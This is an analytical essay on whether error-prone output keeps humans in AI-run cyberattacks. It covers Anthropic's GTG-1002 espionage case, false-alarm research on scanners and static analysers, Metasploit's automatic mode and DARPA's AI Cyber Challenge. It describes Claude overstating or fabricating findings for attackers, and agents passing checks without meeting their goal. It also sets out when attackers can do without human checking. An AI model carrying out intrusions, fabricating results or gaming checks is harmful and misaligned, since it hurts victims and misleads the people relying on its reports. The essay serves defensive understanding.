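# Does unreliable output limit the autonomy of AI attack agents?

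## The claim that errors keep people in AI-run attacks

An AI attack agent is a language model that attacks computer systems by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with software tools and reading the result. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on what it believed to be the first documented case of a large cyberattack that such agents had mostly carried out themselves. The attackers, a group that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state, ran their agents on Claude. According to Anthropic, the model often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated data, so the operators had to validate every result it claimed. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

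*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI models, repeated that remark nine months later in the present tense, citing two commentaries from the weeks after the campaign became public. Whether the claim holds beyond the models of 2025 matters to defenders, because if it does, they can expect every serious intrusion to involve a person, whose working hours and attention are limited.

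### What the operators delegated

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign, according to Anthropic's web summary of the same title (2025).

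An intrusion proceeds in stages, and in Anthropic's account people kept a different part of each.

| Stage | In plain words | What people did in GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Someone decides whom to attack, and for what | Entered the target |
| Reconnaissance | The intruder maps the organisation's computers and services | Very little; agents worked on several targets at once |
| Finding and using a flaw | The intruder finds a weakness and gets in through it | Read the agent's findings and approved the break-in |
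| Stealing credentials and spreading | The intruder collects passwords and keys and uses them to reach more machines | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems |
| Taking data | The intruder sorts through what it can reach and copies out what is valuable | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | The intruder documents the work so that others can continue it | Nothing; the agents wrote the documentation |

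The approvals took minutes of reading after hours of machine work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic analysis, adds that a person directed the final download of stolen data. It also compares the group's methods with those of other banned accounts, 832 in all. GTG-1002 used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts rated as medium risk. It differed from them in the software around the model, which let the model chain those techniques without an instruction at each step.

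Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the tempo and volume of requests, and it could see only what passed through Claude, so the figure leaves out work that people did elsewhere. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the system, and that people did it. (The article's opening describes the 30 targets as 30 breaches, which Anthropic never reported.) Leaving out the framework overstates the model's share of the work in this campaign. It matters less for a forecast, because a group that has built such software can reuse it on the next target.

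### What outside researchers doubted

Researchers outside the company disputed different parts of its account as soon as it appeared. Some found the attacks ordinary. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Jonathan Allon of the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a "bog standard attack", according to ACS's *World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI*. Both may be right, but their objections don't refute the autonomy claim, because an agent can run old tools unattended as well as new ones. Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos described the change more accurately in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, saying that the agent replaced the person who would normally run the tools.

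In the same article Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that models give attackers what they want 90% of the time while everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. Many people who used the models of 2025 would recognise the complaint, but Tentler mistook the share of the work done by AI for its success rate. The attackers broke into only a handful of about 30 targets, which an unreliable agent could do if it was aimed at many organisations.

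Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, disputed the autonomy claim in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She called the operation a hybrid, closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy, because chaining complex phases without human validation remains difficult and the invented credentials needed manual correction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also thought the story was overstated, but he found some details credible, including the correction of invented findings.

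Klein conceded much of this. He told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic, and that the model listed a target's assets but did not test them until a person had reviewed the list. CyberScoop found at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checks the output or sends the model back to work. The usage logs also suggest that people were involved. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appears to have stopped for a Chinese holiday, whereas an operation that needed no people could have run continuously.

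There is little public evidence of how large the error problem is. Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would let other defenders recognise the same intruder. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the whole thing a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Klein replied that the company had shared the indicators privately. Anthropic included them in its next large threat report, in September 2026, but Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the report still gave no overall figures for misuse.

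Indicators would not have settled the question. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said information was missing on where the model hallucinated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the outputs were. Anthropic said that overstatement happened "frequently" and fabrication "occasionally", but gave no count of either. It also did not explain why most targets were not breached, so it is unclear whether the agents' errors or the targets' own defences protected them. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes even the operation's impact as unknown.

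Anthropic's evidence shows that the model made things up and that the operators kept approval points, steps at which the operation waited for a person's decision. It does not show that the errors were the reason for the approval points. The head of a spy agency might well want to approve an attack on a foreign ministry even if the agent made no errors.

### Degrees of autonomy

Mitrokotsa's distinction between automation and autonomy has a longer history in robotics. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, applied it to security tools some months before the GTG-1002 report. He uses "automation" to mean carrying out predefined tasks without intervention, like a factory robot that repeats the same weld thousands of times. An autonomous system has to perceive its surroundings, reason about what it does not know and adapt to situations its designers never programmed.

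From this Mayoral-Vilches built a scale of six levels. Level 0 has no tools, and at level 1 a person directs simple tools. At level 2 a model suggests steps and a person executes them. At level 3 the system can run a complete attack sequence in a well-defined setting, and at level 4 it handles a whole security assessment with minimal help. At level 5 it does every task in all conditions without a person. He put the best systems of mid-2025, including one from his own company, at levels 3 to 4, and he excludes from level 5 any system that a person can veto at any point.

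His main example was XBOW, a commercial testing system that had topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay for reports of security flaws. XBOW's makers advertised it as needing no human input, yet their security team reviewed its reports before submission. Mayoral-Vilches concluded that the system needed people to filter out its mistakes. The makers said the review was required to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, which an attacker would not have to follow. Some of his other reasons for keeping a person involved, such as legal responsibility and deciding how to disclose a flaw, also apply only to people who mean to behave well.

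Level 5 is a poor test for forecasting attacks, because no human intruder succeeds in all conditions either. A more useful measure is how much of an operation ran without a person choosing, approving or correcting steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) arranged its later cases by this kind of autonomy. In the least autonomous cases, people used the model in conversation, as an engineering assistant. In others, the model ran commands on victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. In the most autonomous cases, agents worked on several victims for hours or days with minimal supervision, and some scheduled jobs ran with no person involved. GTG-1002 ran unattended for long stretches between approvals, but it was less autonomous than this last group.

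Scales for AI agents outside security are similar. The scale by Feng and colleagues, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts, ranks agents by the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch. But placing a real system on such a scale is harder than designing the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of these taxonomies, found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These benchmarks measure whether an agent can do a task, but whether anyone would let it work unwatched also depends on the consequences of failure.

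A person's approval can also be a stronger or weaker check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, counts an approval as informed only if the person sees the evidence and its uncertainty, and forms a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. GTG-1002's operators read the agent's findings and recommendations together. They controlled what happened next, but they would catch an invented finding only if they checked the evidence behind the summary.

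All these scales concern execution, which should be kept separate from the choice of target and goal. Guru and colleagues summed up GTG-1002 as human intent and AI execution. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people across its newer cases still chose the targets, reviewed the results, and made money from them. People may review results because agents make errors, but errors don't explain why people choose the targets, since even an agent that never failed would have to get its purpose from somewhere. An operation in which a person names a victim in the morning and collects the data in the evening is therefore unattended in the sense that matters to a defender.

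### Five ways for an agent to be wrong

Anthropic mentioned passwords that did not work and supposed discoveries that turned out to be public information. Agents make other kinds of errors too, and whether a human supervisor can help depends on the kind of error. Suppose a library uses an agent to find missing books and order replacements.

- A false positive is a reported result that is not real. The agent lists a book as missing when it stands one shelf further down.
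- A fabricated result is a false positive that the model invented. The agent gives an order number for a replacement it never ordered.
- A false negative is a real thing missed. A book is gone, and the agent passes over the gap.
- Stopping early while claiming completion: the agent checks three floors of five and reports the whole building done.
- A wrong action changes something that should have stayed as it was. The agent deletes a book from the catalogue that a reader has merely borrowed.

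A librarian can catch the first two errors by going through the agent's list and checking the shelf or ringing the supplier, and can prevent the last by approving each change in advance. Neither check reveals the missed gap, which appears on no list, and the two unvisited floors come to light only if someone asks for proof of the visit. Similarly, an operator who approves an attack agent's actions during an intrusion sees only what the agent reports and proposes, so the operator does not catch false negatives or early stops. The attacker loses opportunities through these errors, and human approval does not recover them.

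The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February, attributes the limits of autonomous attacks to different faults: agents issue irrelevant commands, lose track of the state of the operation, and fail to recover from simple errors without help. These are wrong actions and breakdowns, whereas Anthropic had stressed false claims. After a breakdown, someone has to restart or steer the agent rather than check its claims. The report added that nobody had yet reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from end to end. That stopped being true in July 2026, when agents under evaluation breached the AI company Hugging Face.

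### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the reasoning behind Anthropic's remark runs as follows.

1. Attack agents err often.
2. Checking their results is costly, in time, money or exposure.
3. Errors accumulate over the many steps of an intrusion.
4. Mistakes hurt the attacker.

Therefore people must stay in the loop until the agents' reliability passes some threshold.

GTG-1002 gives the first premise some support, but only for models available in September 2025 and without an error rate. Its evidence on the second is ambiguous. The operators had to validate the model's claims, but Anthropic also described agents that tested stolen credentials themselves and software that confirmed whether a flaw was usable. An invented password fails at the first login, so no expert has to check it. The argument needs the stronger claim that checking takes a person, and Mayoral-Vilches and his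 opponents disagree about that. XBOW's makers built validators, programs that test each finding automatically. Mayoral-Vilches granted that these reduce false positives but held that they cannot settle novel cases, and that they strengthen automation without proving autonomy. That may be a fair distinction between the terms, but an attacker who no longer needs a person benefits whichever term applies.

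The third premise depends on whether an agent notices and corrects failed steps within the same run. An agent that does so can make many errors during a long operation and still succeed. Without such correction, a modest failure rate at each step adds up to a serious risk that the whole intrusion fails.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, because the second can support either conclusion. If checking an agent's output takes a lot of work, an attacker has reason to employ a checker only when unchecked mistakes would set the attack back more than the checking does. When mistakes do little damage to the attack, the work involved is a reason to skip the checks and let the agent fail. GTG-1002 provides little evidence of how much mistakes hurt attackers, because Anthropic traced the detection of the campaign to the sustained nature of the activity and did not report that a mistake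 by the model gave it away.

The "must" in the conclusion therefore depends on what the attacker stands to gain and lose. The reliability threshold is the success rate above which an attacker does better by letting the AI act unchecked than by checking its actions first, and it varies between attackers. A spy who has spent a year getting into one ministry stands to lose a great deal from a single mistake, while a criminal targeting a thousand companies can accept some failures.

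Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that errors limit full autonomy, not that they limit scale. Anthropic's figure of four to six human decisions was per campaign, and in its report a campaign begins when an operator enters a target. (*BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, gives the figure as though it covered all 30 targets.) At that rate, 30 targets would have required 120 to 180 decisions if every attack had been completed, though most were not. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. The operators were still needed, but they could attack far more organisations than before.

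The need for a person limits the number of victims only when there are more decisions than the available people can make. It does not limit the damage to any one victim. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's September 2026 report.

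## What false alarms did to scanners and static analysis

Programs that search for security flaws produced false reports long before language models did, and their users have had decades to decide how to handle these reports. Their experience is a good first test of the idea that unreliable output forces people to stay involved. It is most relevant to the premise that checking results takes a lot of effort.

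Static analysis examines a program's source code without running it. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe how they turned an academic analyser into a commercial product, Coverity, and give a simple example of a check. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, and a program that takes a lock must release it afterwards. The analyser follows the possible paths through the code and warns the developer about any path that takes a lock without releasing it.

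A vulnerability scanner works from the outside, sending requests to the machines on a network or the pages of a website and comparing the responses with a list of known weaknesses, such as outdated mail server software.

Scanners and static analysers both work from incomplete information. A scanner may report a flaw because a server shows an old version number, even though the owner has already repaired the flaw. An analyser can't follow everything a program might do, so it uses rules of thumb that overestimate the danger in some places and underestimate it in others. Nobody can build an analyser free of both false positives and false negatives, as Umann and Porkoláb note in *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* (2025), a review of surveys of developers.

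### Why rare flaws produce mostly false reports

Suppose a tool examines 10,000 places in a program, and 10 of them contain a real flaw. The tool detects 90% of the flaws and raises a false alarm at 1% of the other 9,990 places. It therefore produces about 109 reports, of which 9 are real, for a precision of about 8%. If each report takes 30 minutes to check, the whole list takes about 54 hours, or 6 hours for each real flaw found.

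In general, if the base rate is *b*, the share of real flaws that the tool detects is *d*, and the share of sound places that set off an alarm is *f*, then

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

and the verification cost of each real finding is the cost of one check divided by the precision. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters.

| Change to the example | Real flaws found | False reports | Precision | Checking time per real flaw |
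|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | about 100 | 8% | 6 hours |
| The tool detects every flaw | 10 | about 100 | 9% | 5.5 hours |
| False alarms at 0.1% of sound places | 9 | about 10 | 47% | about 1 hour |
| 100 real flaws among the 10,000 places | 90 | about 99 | 48% | about 1 hour |

Detecting every flaw would hardly help, because finding more flaws doesn't remove any false alarms. Cutting false alarms to a tenth lets the checker confirm almost six times as many real flaws per hour, and so does searching somewhere with ten times as many flaws.

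*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines the same problem in the alarms that defenders install to detect break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test without considering how rare the thing it tests for is. If a medical test is right 99% of the time, for both the sick and the healthy, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

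Axelsson then imagined a small office network with a few tens of workstations, one security officer and about a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, or 20 records in the million. A detector that flagged all 20 and misfired on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records would be right two times out of three. If it misfired on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. He assumed these figures rather than measuring them, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the details when harmless records outnumber the others by 50,000 to one.

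Nobody had tested how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, so Axelsson turned to research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

"False-alarm rate" has two easily confused senses. Axelsson means the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, which is 1% in the first row of the table. Software developers usually mean the share of reports that are false, which is 92% for the same tool. The tolerated rates below all use the developers' sense. To cut its share of false reports from 92% to 20%, the tool in the example could raise only about two false alarms in 9,990 sound places.

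### How many false reports developers put up with

Bessey and colleagues drew on their experience with Coverity, which about 700 customers had licensed by the end of 2009. In their experience, once more than 30% of the reports are false, developers can easily start to ignore the tool, and real errors get lost among the false ones. People who have stopped trusting the tool then dismiss its more complicated real findings as false, which makes them trust it even less. The company aimed to keep false reports below 20% for its established checks, and it usually chose to miss some bugs rather than raise more false alarms.

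The first few reports mattered most. If perhaps three in a row were false, people wrote the tool off.

At first Coverity expected better technology to eliminate the problem. It abandoned that hope because customers also rejected correct warnings. One programmer insisted, even after a heated argument, that the language standard allowed a program to write one element past the end of an array, which it does not. Customers commonly labelled a warning false when they didn't understand it, so the company dropped some checks whose results were hard to explain. For many years it had no check for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program run at the same time and interfere with each other, because these errors were harder to explain than to find.

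The 30% figure is a vendor's rule of thumb, and Bessey and colleagues warn against generalising from one company. It also comes partly from sales trials in which an engineer ran the tool on a customer's code and, within hours or days, presented the results to people who could decline to buy.

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each and watched most of them use a tool. All 20 thought static analysis was worth using, but 14 complained about the output, including its volume and false positives, and 19 said the tools didn't explain well enough what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead. One developer found sifting through the warnings so arduous that his reaction on seeing them was "ehhh forget this". Others thought they could live with many false reports if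 the tools presented them better. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common these complaints are, and all the participants had used such tools, so the study doesn't cover developers who never tried one.

The best source for numbers is a survey at Microsoft, reported in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016). Christakis and Bird asked 2,000 randomly chosen developers for the largest share of false reports each would tolerate, and 375 replied.

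| Share of reports that are false | Developers who would accept it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 24% |

By this standard, even a tool that met Coverity's 20% target would raise too many false alarms for three in four developers, and the tool in the worked example, at 92%, would raise far too many. But these are stated preferences, and developers may well tolerate more than they say when a tool proves useful. Only 9% had used program analysis and then given it up, most often citing a change in team policy, a move to another team or company, or the lack of a tool that fitted their needs. It was more common to keep the tool and suppress some of its warnings, as about 46% did. The top complaint in the survey was that the wrong checks were switched on by default.

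Christakis and Bird's survey only partly supports their conclusion that developers care much more about false alarms than about missed flaws. When developers ranked 15 possible complaints, "too many false positives" came third and "misses too many issues" came second to last. But when they had to choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false alarms even if that meant missing some real issues, and 50.7% preferred to find more real issues and put up with the false alarms. The two results probably differ because people complain about what they can see. A false alarm interrupts their work, while a missed flaw is invisible until it does damage, a point that Bessey and colleagues also make. So the complaints probably overstate how much developers would give up to avoid false alarms.

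### How timing changed the cost of a warning

Google tried several ways of getting its engineers to act on warnings. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, an analyser for Java code.

In 2006 Google ran FindBugs every night over all its code and displayed the results on a dashboard, which engineers rarely visited. In a second attempt, a small team sorted the new warnings by hand and filed reports on the most important ones. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers joined in and reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings they reviewed, but fixed only 16%, or 640. Many of the others were real errors that weren't worth fixing. Sadowski and colleagues concluded that sorting warnings by hand was unsustainable at a large scale. In a third attempt,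 FindBugs posted its warnings as comments while colleagues reviewed a proposed change to the code. Google dropped this in 2011, partly because false positives had made users lose confidence in the tool.

Google then set limits on "effective false positives", which are warnings that the developer who sees them does nothing about, whether or not they are correct. It allows none from checks that can stop a program from being built, and up to 10% from checks that appear during code review. It enforces the 10% limit by counting clicks on two buttons shown with each warning, "Please fix" and "Not useful". If the "Not useful" clicks for an analyser exceed 10% of the "Please fix" clicks, the team switches the analyser off until its authors have improved it. By January 2018 reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times a day.

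Counting clicks treats misunderstandings as errors by design. One check was correct, but about once a week an engineer complained that it was wrong. The team rewrote the check's message without changing the analysis, and the complaints stopped.

Facebook's experience suggests that false alarms are not the only reason developers ignore reports. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how a team first ran Infer, an analyser that finds crashes and similar errors, once a night over the whole Android app. The team went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers best placed to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, but almost no one acted on the issues they were assigned.

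Then they ran the same analysis whenever a developer submitted a change for review. Developers went from fixing almost none of the reported issues to fixing more than 70%, although the share of false reports was the same.

The developers explained that a report arriving overnight pulled them away from other work and often concerned code they no longer thought about or had never written. During a review, they already had the code in mind. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the first trial involved few issues and the second mostly showed people errors they had just introduced. But the difference is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that how much a false report disrupts work depends heavily on who receives it and when, so we can't judge whether a tool is usable from its error rate alone.

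The tolerance for false alarms also depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do. Facebook accepts more false positives in security checks than in others. Its security analyser, Zoncolan, sends possible flaws to an on-call security engineer, who decides whether to comment on the code change, and specialists can search and sort the full list of alarms. Zoncolan detected 43% of the company's severe security bugs, more than manual reviews or outside bug hunters did. People kept reviewing the alarms because the findings were valuable enough to justify the work.

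Other users of security tools seem to have similar priorities. Umann and Porkoláb describe a 2024 survey of 175 developers who used such tools. Most had never changed the settings, but those who had were more likely to have turned checks on than off. Umann and Porkoláb contrast this with the earlier studies of general-purpose analysers, whose users preferred less noise.

False alarms limited these tools in several ways. Many developers ignored the output or suppressed parts of it, and vendors left out some real findings to keep the rest credible. Google allowed only precise checks to run and showed each warning to someone who could judge it quickly, so it mostly didn't need a person to sort results for everyone else, though Facebook kept specialists for security. Having a person check unreliable output was one possible solution, but it was expensive, and organisations avoided it where they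 could.

### What happened to Metasploit's automatic mode

All these users were defending or improving their own software. The history of attack tools is a closer comparison, and the best documented example is Metasploit. It is a free collection of ready-made attack programs, called modules, that the security company Rapid7 maintains. Companies hire testers to attack their systems with it, and criminals use it too.

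Metasploit once had an automatic mode, db_autopwn, that compared scan results with Metasploit's collection of attack modules and launched those that seemed to match, without a person choosing each one. In December 2009 Rapid7 added a setting that restricted the mode to modules above a chosen level of reliability. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 3.3.3 Exploit Rankings* (2009), which announced the setting, describes a demonstration on a scanned network. Without the restriction, the mode proposed 18 attacks. With the strictest setting, it proposed three, launched all of them and got into one machine. One demonstration is weak evidence of typical success rates, but it does show that the errors took little effort to handle, because nobody had to study the two failures to learn which attack had worked.

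Metasploit removed its automatic mode, db_autopwn, in 2011. When a user asked where it had gone, a maintainer replied that the project was now actively discouraging built-in automation of this kind (todb, 2011, *db_autopwn command?*). The project still holds this position. Its *Acceptance Guidelines* state that the automatic modes "rarely did what users expected" and became very hard to configure as the options multiplied. Rapid7 (2011) wrote that db_autopwn was more likely to crash than to produce useful results, and that its code had started as a joke and never became stable.

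Rapid7 did not give up on automated attacks when it removed db_autopwn, and its complaint was about badly built software, which is a different problem from false reports. In the same post, it said that its customers were using the paid version for automated exploitation outside working hours and to test passwords at dozens of remote sites at once. A volunteer maintained db_autopwn as a separate add-on. Rapid7's *Weekly Metasploit WrapUp* (2015) records that a second version of the automatic mode for web browsers joined the free collection that year, despite the guidelines. Rapid7's *Using Exploits*, part of the manual for the paid version, still describes automated attacks, which the software plans from the scan results. The user sets a minimum reliability and can have the software skip devices known to be fragile, such as printers and industrial controllers. Rapid7 was selling automation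 as a product, so quality may not have been its only reason for removing db_autopwn from the free version.

The minimum reliability comes from a ranking that gives every module one of seven grades. In its documentation, Metasploit defines them roughly as follows.

| Rank | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Never crashes the service it attacks |
| Great | Has a default target, and either detects the right target or checks the version first |
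| Good | Works on the most common version of the software, without detecting which version is there |
| Normal | Otherwise reliable, but needs a particular, less common version that it can't reliably detect |
| Average | Generally unreliable or difficult, but succeeds at least half the time on common systems |
| Low | Succeeds less than half the time on common systems |
| Manual | Succeeds 15% of the time or less and mostly just crashes the target, or does nothing until a user configures it |

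Metasploit's module ranking combines the chance that an attack works with the harm it does to the target when it fails. Both matter to a hired tester, because crashing a client's server can halt the client's business. Rapid7's *5 Tips to Ensure Safe Penetration Tests with Metasploit* (2012) therefore advises testers to use only the top two ranks on live systems. It adds that the less reliable modules can still let in an attacker who doesn't care whether the target stays up, and recommends trying everything on a test copy of the system. Testers and attackers should set different minimum ranks, even though the modules fail equally often for both, because a failure has different consequences for each.

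Metasploit also gives defenders a way to check a scanner's reports for false alarms. Rapid7's *Working with the Vulnerability Validation Wizard* describes a feature that scans machines and then tries attacks on them. Here too, the advice is to use modules from the top two ranks. A successful attack shows that a reported flaw is real without a specialist having to judge the report. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the report was false, because the module may have been at fault.

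### What an attacker can throw away

A developer who receives a list of warnings has to decide whether each one is real and fix those that are, and the fixes are often why the list is unwelcome. Engineers at Google left real errors alone because fixing them wasn't worth the effort. Software maintainers who now receive AI-written vulnerability reports are in the same position. But an attacker doesn't have to fix anything, may need only one real flaw, and can discard the rest.

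In the worked example, the tool produced about 109 reports, 9 of them real, and each takes a person half an hour to check. A defender who wants to be safe has to check them all, which takes 54 hours. An attacker who checks them in random order and stops at the first real flaw needs 11 checks on average, or about five and a half hours. If an automatic check took half a minute instead, the attacker would finish in under six minutes. The tool's precision would still be 8%, but its errors would be only a minor nuisance to the attacker.

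Attackers can also tolerate missing far more flaws. A much stricter version of the tool might detect only 30% of the real flaws but raise a false alarm at just 1 in 10,000 sound places. It would then report three real flaws and about one false one. This would serve a defender badly, because seven flaws would stay open. Bessey and colleagues accepted a milder version of this trade-off when they gave up real bugs for the sake of credibility, and half of the developers at Microsoft were unwilling to do so. An intruder needs only one way in and would have three, on a list that is about 75% accurate.

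Attackers can also partly choose the base rate. A developer has to check their company's code however few flaws it contains, but a criminal who doesn't mind which company to rob can search where flaws are common, such as in systems whose owners are slow to install updates. In the earlier table, ten times as many flaws raised precision from 8% to 48% with the same tool.

These advantages shrink when the attacker wants one particular victim. A spy who has to get into a certain ministry can't switch to an easier target, and if the ministry's systems have only two usable flaws, the attempt fails when the spy misses both. The base rate of useful findings may also be lower for an attacker than for a developer, because many real bugs can't be used to break in. Attackers often have to check a finding by trying it on somebody else's machine, where a failure may give them away, a risk that a developer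 at Google doesn't run when dismissing a warning.

Metasploit's ranking is a limited guide to attack agents because it grades fixed programs. A module does much the same thing each time, so its makers can grade it in advance, and users can set a minimum rank and let the tool run unattended. Static analysis has the same advantage. Coverity stores a developer's verdict on each warning and applies it again when the warning returns, so nobody has to judge it twice. A language model generates new actions for each target, and they may differ if it runs again on the same one. Users can measure its average success rate, but that gives them much less reason to trust any particular claim in its output.

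The evidence from the older tools that applies best to attack agents is about how people check unreliable output. Software tests each lead as carefully as the last, however many have been false, but people become less careful. The developers in these studies stopped reading warnings at error rates well below that of the tool in the example. The same could easily happen to the operators of an attack agent if they have to read its findings, as those of GTG-1002 did. They might approve whatever the agent proposes to get through the list, or grow so used to invented discoveries that they dismiss a real one. Either way, they would still be reviewing the agent's work, but their review would be much less useful to the attacker.

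## What it costs to check an agent's results

People who read long lists of doubtful findings stop paying attention, so an attacker would rather have software check the findings. Whether software can do this depends on the type of finding.

### Which claims have a quick answer

An invented password fails at the first login, but no server can confirm an agent's claim to have found valuable sales records.

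| The agent's claim | What would settle it | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|
| This password works | A login attempt | Within seconds |
| This flaw lets us in | An attempt to use it on the target | Within seconds or minutes |
| I have copied the customer database | Opening the copy and counting the records | Within minutes |
| I have searched every machine | Comparing a log of the machines visited with a full list, if the intruder has one | Within minutes, but the log doesn't show how well the agent searched |
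| This data is valuable | A buyer's offer, a victim's payment or a sponsor's opinion | After days or months |
| This system is real and not a decoy | Often nothing, until the defenders respond | Unpredictable |
| Nobody has noticed us | Nothing, because careful defenders may keep quiet | When the defenders act, if they do |

Software can check passwords, flaws and copied files without a person, and GTG-1002's agents already tested stolen passwords themselves. A login attempt takes seconds of machine time, whereas judging one report of a flaw in Google's Chrome browser used to take 5 to 30 minutes or more, most of it an expert's time, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Google is now automating that work too, with a mixture of fixed rules and AI.

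A person doesn't necessarily have to check everything else. Someone who knows what the attacker wants can judge whether data is valuable, but the attacker can also describe those goals to a model, or copy everything and sort it later. When the question is whether a server is a decoy or whether the defenders have noticed the intrusion, a person sees the same responses from the target as the agent does. Experience may help the person interpret those responses, but it doesn't give them a way to test whether their interpretation is right.

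### How proof by demonstration changed flaw-finding

Researchers who used language models to look for security flaws soon had more plausible reports than anyone could check, as developers had with static analysis. Many of these researchers now accept a reported flaw only if it comes with a demonstration that triggers it.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, built a competition around this rule. Its AI Cyber Challenge ended in August 2025 with a final in which seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching 53 software projects for flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' records and the teams' code. The teams could not touch their systems during the final, so nobody could remove false findings by hand. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the projects. To claim one, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave,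 such as by crashing, and the organisers then ran that input themselves.

A demonstration earned up to 2 points and a repair up to 6. Simply judging whether someone else's report was true earned at most 1. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score for a project only mildly, by 6% if half were wrong and by 13% if 60% were. Even so, one team, Theori, lost 16.3 points this way and finished third, 8.7 points behind the runner-up.

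DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per successful task. DARPA later put the share found at 86%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems also found 25 real flaws that nobody had planted. Breakdowns held several teams back. The systems from Theori and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, stopped working partway through, and nobody was allowed to restart them.

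The final also allows a small comparison between triggering a flaw and asking a language model whether it is real. The organisers sent the teams 13 reports of supposed flaws, 8 true and 5 false, and asked for verdicts. Three teams relied mainly on demonstrations and called a report true when it matched a flaw they had already triggered. Together they submitted 16 verdicts, of which 14 were right. Two other teams relied mainly on a language model's judgement. Each gave verdicts on all 13 reports, and one got 10 right and the other 9. Calling every report true would have got 8 right.

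As with Metasploit's trial attacks, a failed demonstration was only weak evidence that a report was false, so the teams that relied on demonstrations could confirm reports but had no good way to reject them.

Automatic checks also make mistakes. One planted flaw crashed the program only when the same input ran a second time, so systems that ran each input once threw away valid demonstrations of it.

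Repairs were harder to check, because a good repair has to do more than stop the crash. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents, ran automatic tests on every repair they produced, and had two reviewers read the ones that passed. The reviewers found that 20 of the 53 passing repairs from one agent were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 from the other. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The model fees for both agents came to about $340, while the manual review took two person-weeks.

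Both agents used a model from February 2025, so their error rates are out of date, but the difficulty doesn't depend on the model. An agent that keeps working until a check passes may pass it without achieving what the check was meant to measure. Attackers face this problem whenever a check measures only part of what they want. For example, an agent could pass a check that counts the gigabytes it has copied even if the files are useless to the attacker.

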